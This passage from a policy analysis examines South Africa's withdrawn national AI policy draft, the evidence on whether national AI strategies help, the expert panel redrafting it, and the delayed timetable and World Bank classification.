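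After a policy, inventors filed patents that were more novel, meaning their text had less in common with other AI patents of the time. Patent filings kept growing, but more slowly than in the comparison group, until they began to recover after about three years. Other inventors also cited the patents less on average. Liu and colleagues attribute the slower growth and fewer citations to inventors attempting riskier projects, which take longer and fail more often.

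The policies in the study were largely research grants, fellowships, computing centres and similar programmes, so the results are mostly about public support for research. The results also concern inventors, whose work the World Bank team would call advancing AI. They don't directly address a South African clinic or shop that wants to use an existing tool.

### Investors and regulators

Nobody appears to have measured how investors respond when a government publishes an AI strategy. Brookings' *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* maps AI funding from 2014 to 2025 and finds that most countries specialise in AI that suits their existing economies. Estonia, for example, is strong in digital government and health, and Brazil has activity in farm technology and logistics. Investors probably look first at a country's existing industries. But governments also tend to write strategies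 around those industries, so the strategies may still have some effect on funding.

According to the UN Innovation Network's *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets*, the World Bank Group's own guide for attracting AI investment focuses on four practical conditions: data governance, digital infrastructure, procurement and institutional capacity. A good strategy could help a government improve all four, but investors can check most of them without reading the strategy.

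The case for guiding regulators looks stronger at first. In the World Bank blog post *AI readiness is a policy choice*, the economist Pierre Mandon identifies 24 countries, not including South Africa, that are readier for AI than expected. Regulation and ethics contributed most to their advantage at every income level.

Regulation and ethics is also one of the four components of the index that Mandon used to measure readiness, so a country that passes a privacy law scores higher even if people there don't use AI more. The index dates from 2023, and at least two of the 24 countries, Costa Rica and Sri Lanka, were not on Stanford HAI's list of released strategies in January 2024. They evidently did well on regulation and the other components before they had a national AI strategy.

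### How few policies anyone has evaluated

Few governments have evaluated their own AI programmes, though doing so could have settled some of these questions. Aaronson's *Building Trust in AI* (2023) reviewed the 814 programmes that 62 countries had reported to the OECD by August 2022 and found evaluations of only four, or 0.49 percent. Without evaluations, governments had little basis for saying whether the other 810 had worked well.

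The OECD replied that most of the initiatives had started in 2019 or 2020 and that it might be too early to evaluate them. That was reasonable in 2022, but programmes from those years are now six or seven years old, long enough for at least a first assessment. Aaronson's count is four years old, so the share may have risen since.

She also found that governments' reports to the OECD did not always match their own websites, and sometimes there was no evidence that a government had acted. A long list of initiatives is therefore not a reliable sign of progress.

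*Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists indicators a government could use to evaluate its strategy, including the numbers of AI patents, papers, researchers, postgraduates and start-ups. These are useful for tracking an industry, but most would probably have risen over the past few years without any strategy. To estimate a strategy's effect, a government needs some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

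Onunwa and Shehu conclude that Africa's next phase should be "less about drafting new strategies" and more about implementation, evaluation and cooperation. They want governments to publish monitoring results so that others can verify progress. They also want strategies written into law, which would make them harder to ignore but also harder to revise.

### The World Bank's position

Bergman and Appaya state that their World Bank handbook "does not presume that every country needs a national AI strategy". They think most countries would benefit from a strategic approach to AI, but that approach doesn't have to be a formal national strategy. A government can combine rules for particular sectors with codes of conduct and international principles, or include AI in a broader digital plan.

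Bergman and Appaya expect a national strategy to benefit countries that are investing in AI or plan to, provided the government backs it with enough money, staff and technology. They advise governments to reconsider periodically whether they need one, because the need for central guidance may grow as more people use AI. They also warn that most AI strategies have not been in effect for long, so governments should learn from older plans for broadband, online services and digital identity, which suffered from fragmented projects and weak support from the people involved.

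A government that followed the handbook's advice and put AI in its general digital strategy would not meet the map's requirement for a stand-alone document. The handbook and the Report come from different teams and have different purposes, but a reader who saw only the map could easily think the World Bank wants every country to write a strategy.

South Africa would probably benefit from a published strategy, because its government wants to invest in AI and would have to involve several departments and regulators. But by the handbook's reasoning, the delay is harmful only if the government does nothing else in the meantime.

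### Regulation without a strategy

The government can do a good deal in the meantime. The World Bank's Report advises governments to start with voluntary industry standards, which technical experts write and can update much faster than a parliament can amend a law. But under voluntary standards, companies may neglect wider social harms when fixing them would cost money.

Where voluntary standards fall short, the team recommends enforcing existing laws before writing new ones. Senegal's data protection commission, for example, blocked an attempt to monitor employees with facial recognition. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that AI cannot replace human judgment in court decisions, and the Philippine government temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit content. The team also notes that evidence on whether broad AI laws work is still emerging.

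The World Bank's *Global Trends in AI Governance* (2025) finds that no single solution suits every country, and lists self-governance, non-binding rules, legislation and supervised trials as options. The OECD advises African governments to check their existing laws for relevant provisions before drafting new ones. Where regulators have little capacity, improving enforcement may help more than creating a new institution.

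Some South African statutes already apply to AI. The Protection of Personal Information Act, for example, applies whenever a system processes personal data. Section 71 restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling, such as credit scoring, if they have legal consequences for a person or affect them substantially. The Act allows exceptions, including for some contracts, but the person must then have a chance to respond and get enough information about the logic behind the decision.

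*Putting AI to work for South Africans* (Fourie, 2026) proposes using the Competition Act against excessive concentration among AI suppliers. The Competition Commission can already hold market inquiries, so it could investigate access to cloud computing and AI models without a new licensing system or regulator.

Existing law still leaves gaps. The data protection Act does not cover an AI tool that gives a farmer bad advice without using personal information, and no general law classifies AI systems by risk. Enforcement against large foreign technology companies is also uncertain. A strategy could identify these gaps and set an order for closing them, but could not close them itself.

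### What holds back governments and firms

The World Bank team also asked the 57 governments in its survey about the obstacles to their own use of AI. In the chart of eight obstacles, a lack of relevant policies, guidelines, frameworks or standards appears at the opposite end from data quality and availability, which the team identifies as the core constraint. Shortages of technical talent, money and staff skills appear much closer to data. The order suggests that a lack of policies is one of the least common serious obstacles.

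For services that deal directly with the public, the team asked about seven obstacles, none of which was a lack of policy. The main ones were poor connectivity, a shortage of skills and few AI tools in local languages.

This is fairly good evidence that governments can start using AI without a national strategy, but weaker evidence that a strategy would not help. A strategy is supposed to deliver better data, more training and larger budgets, and an official who complains about bad data may be describing the result of poor planning. The survey answer also covers internal guidelines and technical standards, so it does not measure the effect of lacking a national strategy alone.

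The World Bank team's business survey had a similar result. Firms in the developing countries surveyed most often gave cost and lack of knowledge as reasons for not using AI, although they could also choose laws and regulations. The survey included firms in Kenya and Nigeria but none in South Africa, and waiting for the government to publish a strategy was not one of the possible answers.

Public servants are not waiting for a national strategy before using AI. Castro (2026), in *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, reports on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including South Africa. Over 70 percent used AI, but only 18 percent thought governments were using it effectively. The ten countries also include France, Singapore and the United Kingdom, which have had national strategies for years. Google sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in government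 use of AI, though the 18 percent figure reflects poorly on that use.

### AI use in South Africa

South Africans have also taken up AI without a national policy. The fullest collection of figures on this is in Fourie's note for the Bureau for Economic Research (BER) at Stellenbosch University, written after the withdrawal. Fourie is the economic historian whom News24 had quoted on the false references. An audit for his note found at least eight false references in the draft, more than News24 had reported.

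| Source | People or activity covered | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BER survey, first quarter of 2026 | 358 registered users of the BER's website | 95 percent of managers and professionals and 91 percent of private individuals used AI in their working week |
| SpendTrend26, by Visa and Discovery Bank | 1,000 credit-card users earning over R100,000 a year | 40 percent used AI at least weekly for buying decisions, and 43 percent paid for an AI subscription |
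| Anthropic Economic Index, one week in February 2026 | Conversations with the chatbot Claude | South Africa accounted for 0.41 percent of worldwide use |

About 78 percent of managers and professionals and 67 percent of private individuals in the BER survey used AI for more than an hour a week. In the card data, payments for AI subscriptions rose by 125 percent in 2025.

These figures do not show how many South Africans use AI. Fourie acknowledges that the BER's respondents chose to take part and that AI users were probably more likely to do so. All three sources lean towards people with bank accounts, jobs and above-average incomes. The managers answered as individuals, so the survey does not show what share of firms has adopted AI.

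Some of the subgroups are tiny. Fourie reports that more than 90 percent of unemployed respondents used AI, but that was eleven of only twelve people. All twelve had also registered on an economic research website, which most unemployed South Africans have not done.

Fourie describes the Claude data as covering every conversation in South Africa, 4,107 in total. But if that was 0.41 percent of the world total, the world total was almost exactly one million, which looks more like a sample. South Africa's share is therefore more informative than the count, and the data cover only one company's product.

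The productivity figures are based on people's own estimates. Thirty-five percent of managers and professionals said AI had added at least 5 percent to their productivity over the past three years, while 82 percent expected a gain of that size over the next three. Among private individuals, 16 percent said AI had made them less productive so far.

Still, these numbers give little reason to think that educated, connected South Africans are waiting for a policy before using AI. But South Africans use Claude mostly for software, with some tutoring and editing, and Fourie finds little use in health, agriculture or public administration. The withdrawn draft had made health and agriculture priorities, and the government has far more influence over public hospitals and farm advice than over software companies.

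### The dispute in South Africa

Schools are the clearest example of institutions that want guidance on AI and don't have it. In a May 2026 TechCentral opinion piece, Celeste Labuschagne, a lecturer who has written teaching materials on coding and robotics, argued that teachers are experimenting with AI on their own because pupils already use it at home. Some pupils will be taught how to use it properly and others won't, and parents cannot tell what their children are being exposed to. She cites an OECD review in which national or system-level guidance was the most common immediate response to AI in education.

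Her argument is persuasive, but the missing guidance would come from the Department of Basic Education, which could issue it without a national AI strategy. She also describes how the department developed a coding and robotics curriculum, announced dates and then returned to basic literacy and numeracy. Teachers were left with material for lessons that never fully happened, so a published plan can also leave schools without support.

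For firms and investors, the argument is mostly about predictability. DLA Piper calls for clearer guidance, and the OECD argues that predictable rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation. This is plausible for a bank or hospital buying an expensive system that regulators might later restrict, but predictability matters less to a small business with a monthly subscription it can cancel.

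Rowen Pillai, the head of the technology company Leantechnovations, takes the opposite view. He wrote in June 2026 that people and businesses are already driving the country's AI revolution, and that the government should provide infrastructure and otherwise "stay out of the way". But he repeats Fourie's figure for the unemployed as if it described usage worldwide, and he claims without naming a source that South Africa's public sector ranks fourth globally in AI adoption. He may mean the index that Castro describes, which ranks only ten countries.

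Fourie makes a more careful case that a poor policy would do harm. Compliance has fixed costs that a multinational can easily absorb but that could be prohibitive for a start-up with three engineers. He also cites a theoretical model in which firms adapt faster than a weak regulator can follow. The regulator opens more cases, but harm does not fall. He argues that South Africa's main constraint is the state's ability to carry out its plans, and the withdrawn draft would have given the state much more to do.

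Evidence from abroad gives this some support. Liu and colleagues found that the novelty and output of AI inventors declined in many European countries after those countries adopted national AI policies. They suggest, but do not establish, that Europe's emphasis on regulation and guidance may be one reason. Patent data also do not measure whether these rules protected people from unfair or dangerous systems, which is their main purpose.

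Fourie and Pillai both describe what the next national AI policy should contain, and neither opposes having one. Fourie thinks most of his programme needs no new legislation. He wants cheaper bandwidth, easier payments for foreign software, better measurement of AI use and fewer new institutions. Some of these changes involve the communications department, the Reserve Bank, the tax authority, the statistics agency and universities. His programme is therefore a reasonable argument for some kind of coordinating plan, though that plan could be much shorter than 86 pages.

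### Evidence that would decide between them

The most useful international test would compare countries that published strategies at different times. If AI use rose faster in countries after they published than in similar countries that had not yet done so, strategies probably help. Researchers would need to separate funded strategies from unfunded ones, because otherwise they might mistake the effects of funding for the effects of publication. They would also need to measure AI use in the same way over several years. The World Bank's business survey is a start, but it covers only seven countries.

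South Africa's statistics agency could survey firms before the new draft appears and again after the government adopts a policy. The survey should include small firms and ask whether they have postponed an AI project, and why. If many blamed uncertainty about future rules, the lack of a policy would be doing real damage. If they mostly blamed costs, slow internet or a shortage of skills, Fourie's priorities would look better. The second survey could also ask how much time and money firms spend on compliance, which would test his warning about start-ups.

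Schools would be easier to study. The education department could give guidance and training to a randomly chosen group of schools first, then compare how teachers and pupils used AI a year later. That would test the effect of guidance directly, and the department could do it without waiting for a national strategy.

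## How South Africa is replacing the draft

In May 2026, a month after withdrawing the draft policy, Solly Malatsi appointed seven outside experts to review it. The panel only gives advice, and the Department, which wrote the first draft, is also writing the second.

### The expert panel

Benjamin Rosman, a computer science professor at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*, lists the other six members:

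- Vukosi Marivate, who directs the University of Pretoria's institute for data science and AI
- Alison Gillwald, of the University of Cape Town and the research group Research ICT Africa
- Heather Irvine, who co-heads the technology practice at the law firm Bowmans
- Tshepo Feela, a member of the National Planning Commission
- Jabu Mtsweni, head of cybersecurity at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
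- Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate

Rosman and Marivate also sat on the academic advisory committee for the World Bank's Report. There is no sign that either worked on the map or its note on South Africa.

The panel has five tasks. It assesses whether the withdrawn draft's positions were sound and its evidence adequate, and identifies sections to revise, expand or remove. It recommends published sources to replace the fictitious ones. It answers specific questions from the minister in writing. Finally, it reads the new draft and an accompanying discussion document, and gives an opinion on whether they reflect its advice and whether any serious concerns remain.

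The evidence review could improve the policy most, because the first draft cited nothing to support its insurance fund or its other new bodies. But Malatsi can reject the panel's advice. The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset* (2026) reports that the panel was due to produce thematic reviews, a consolidated set of recommendations and a final opinion. The panel does not appear to have published any of these, so outsiders cannot tell what it recommended or how much the Department accepted.

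The members had to declare conflicts of interest and are unpaid, with the Department covering only costs such as travel and venues. At the parliamentary briefing on 26 May, MPs asked how Malatsi had chosen them and why he had not held a larger meeting of interested groups instead. According to ITWeb, he replied that the panel balanced academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity, and that the Department would still consult others. That consultation matters because, going by the affiliations the Department gave, no member comes from a trade union or a business association.

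The committee also asked whether the Department needed outsiders because the government lacked the capability to lead on such a fast-moving subject. "The truth of the matter is we don't," Malatsi answered, according to Moonstone. He hopes officials will learn from the experts as they work together.

### What the new policy may contain

The Department has not released the new text. In late July, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the government would provide guidelines and leave sectors to write their own AI strategies. The withdrawn draft also planned sector strategies, but alongside seven national bodies and a three-year timetable. A shorter national document would address the complaint that the first draft created too many institutions. It would also leave more of the work to other departments, some of which may know even less about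 AI.

In November Rosman joined President Cyril Ramaphosa's visit to Silicon Valley and told the South African delegation that adopting AI developed elsewhere would not be enough. He said the country must be able to understand AI systems, build on them, contribute to their development and govern their use, as SAnews' *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (2026) reports. His emphasis differs somewhat from that of the World Bank team, which puts adoption and adaptation first. But he also said South Africa does not need to build everything itself, and the two positions could lead to similar policies.

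He is more pessimistic about jobs. In *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* (van Rooyen, 2026), he says the policy cannot yet fully address these losses. The first draft's measures for job losses were mainly retraining and research, and the second draft may not go much further.

### The timetable announced in May

The Department gave MPs a month-by-month plan, which The Citizen reported.

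| Date | Planned step |
| --- | --- |
| May and June 2026 | Set up the panel and introduce members to the work |
| July | Panel reviews the withdrawn draft |
| August | Panel consolidates its recommendations |
| September | Department completes the new draft |
| October | Panel carries out its final review |
| November and December | Cabinet considers the draft |
| January 2027 | Department publishes it for comment |
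| End of March 2027 | Government finalises the policy |

The January 2027 date was only for a new draft, but a reader could easily miss this from the headline of Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026).

The last two dates are hard to reconcile. Even if the Department had published the draft on 1 January, a public holiday, a 60-day comment period would have ended on 2 March, 29 days before the end of the financial year. If it had published the draft after 30 January, the comment period would have run past the deadline.

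Officials would have had at most 29 days to read the submissions, revise the text and take it back through the government's committees to Cabinet. The first draft was ready for those committees sometime in February 2026, and Cabinet approved it for comment on 25 March, so that stage took at least 25 days. If the revised draft had moved at the same speed, officials would have had at most four days to read the submissions and revise the text.

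The plan for the first draft allowed much more time. Baker McKenzie expected the draft to be published in March 2026 and the policy to be finalised in the financial year ending in March 2027, up to a year later. A shorter comment period would have helped the Department meet its new deadline, but it would have been hard to defend because one of the organisations that found the false references had asked for a longer period the first time.

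Malatsi acknowledged that the March target depended on Cabinet and on the rules for public comment. He wanted to move quickly to avoid a long "policy vacuum".

### The state of the process in December 2026

The Department missed the November date for Cabinet. In May, Malatsi had set the end of the financial year as the deadline for the finished policy. By September, Schutters reported, he was committing only to put the new draft before Cabinet by then. In late October, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) confirmed that Cabinet was due to receive the draft by March 2027 and that public comment would come only afterwards.

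The 30 November deadline was probably for an internal stage of the work, since Cabinet was not expecting the draft for months. The Department does not appear to have announced whether the team met it.

TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that officials working on the new draft AI policy told MPs in November that they had no mandate to brief them. Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026) also reports that the communications committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

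Work on the draft was evidently continuing in early December, when Rosman discussed it in the TechCentral interview *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026).

South Africa can no longer meet its 2026/27 target for a final policy. If Cabinet approves the draft at the end of March 2027 and the Department takes 16 days to publish it, as it did in 2026, a 60-day comment period will end in mid-June. Officials would then need to revise the text and get final approval, so adoption before September 2027 would be quick. If they take the full year that the original plan allowed, the country will not have a policy until about April 2028.

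### The president's action plan

South Africa may publish another national AI document sooner, an action plan covering several sectors. Ramaphosa allowed 90 days for the plan, starting from the delegation's return from Silicon Valley in the second half of November. It is therefore due in mid or late February 2027, before Cabinet is likely to have approved the new draft policy.

The action plan must set out each institution's responsibilities, how the government will fund start-ups, and proposals for investment partnerships in infrastructure and public services. SAnews' *Cabinet backs AI drive to boost economic growth and service delivery* (2026) reports these requirements from a Cabinet briefing on 27 November. In that account, the minister who gave the briefing does not mention the new draft policy or name a department to write the plan.

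If the plan assigns responsibilities in February and the policy later assigns them differently, departments will have conflicting instructions. But a plan with named institutions and funding would supply details that the first draft lacked. The Department could avoid most of the conflict by building its policy around the plan, though that might delay the policy again.

### New checks on AI use and references

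The Department now has internal rules on how staff use AI. In their reports on the May briefing, Mzekandaba and The Citizen said the rules were already in force, while Moonstone said the Department had begun developing them. In June, ITWeb repeated that the Department was enforcing the rules and that they had passed through its governance structures. The Department does not appear to have published them.

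Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, told MPs that the general approach would require staff to disclose when they used AI and check what it produced, and would make someone clearly accountable for any AI output in official work. She also wanted checks that did not depend on staff being honest about their use of AI. The Department is working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance that other departments could use.

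A disclosure rule alone would probably not have prevented the failure, since staff can ignore it. Malatsi accepted that the Department needs safeguards for when staff fail to disclose, deliberately or not.

Malatsi said the panel would authenticate all the references in the new policy. The panel's written mandate is narrower. It must recommend verified sources to replace the fictitious ones, but its final review covers only whether the documents reflect its advice and whether material concerns remain. A false reference added by an official during the redrafting could therefore get through unless the panel checks the whole list during that review.

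The Department has not explained who will look up each reference or how they will record the result. News24's check of the first draft showed that looking up references does not require special software. Someone also needs to read the cited works, because a real article may not support the claim it is cited for.

### What would change South Africa's classification

With only a new draft, South Africa would count as a country with a strategy in preparation. It probably belongs in that category already, so publishing the draft would mainly remove the doubt. Other events would have the following results under the World Bank team's rule.

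| Event | Likely category |
| --- | --- |
| The Department keeps working on an unpublished draft | Strategy in preparation |
| The Department publishes the new draft for comment | Strategy in preparation |
| Cabinet adopts a final policy with a vision and action plan, and the full text goes online | Economy with a national AI strategy |
| The government publishes the president's action plan in full, with a vision for the country | Probably economy with a national AI strategy |
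| Departments publish several sector strategies but no national one | Uncertain |
| Parliament passes an AI Act but the government adopts no strategy | No change |
| The government abandons both the policy and the action plan | No strategy in place |

Cabinet's adoption of a policy might not be enough to add South Africa to the map if the text contains only guidelines. The World Bank team requires an action plan, and a document that leaves all the planning to individual sectors could fail to meet that requirement. The Department could avoid this by including national steps, dates and responsible bodies, as it did in the first draft.

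Sector strategies could still get South Africa onto the map without a national plan, as they did for Lebanon and Switzerland, but the government could not rely on this exception.

The president's action plan could qualify for the map before the policy does. It would be a government document that assigns responsibilities, and its stated aim of making the country an AI hub could serve as a vision. It would not qualify if the government released only a summary or presented it as a list of projects.

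The World Bank chooses a new theme for its flagship report each year, so it may not update the map when South Africa's position changes. Stanford's annual AI Index is more likely to record the change. If its 2027 edition covers developments up to the end of 2026, just as the 2026 edition covered them up to the end of 2025, it will probably still show South Africa's strategy as under development.
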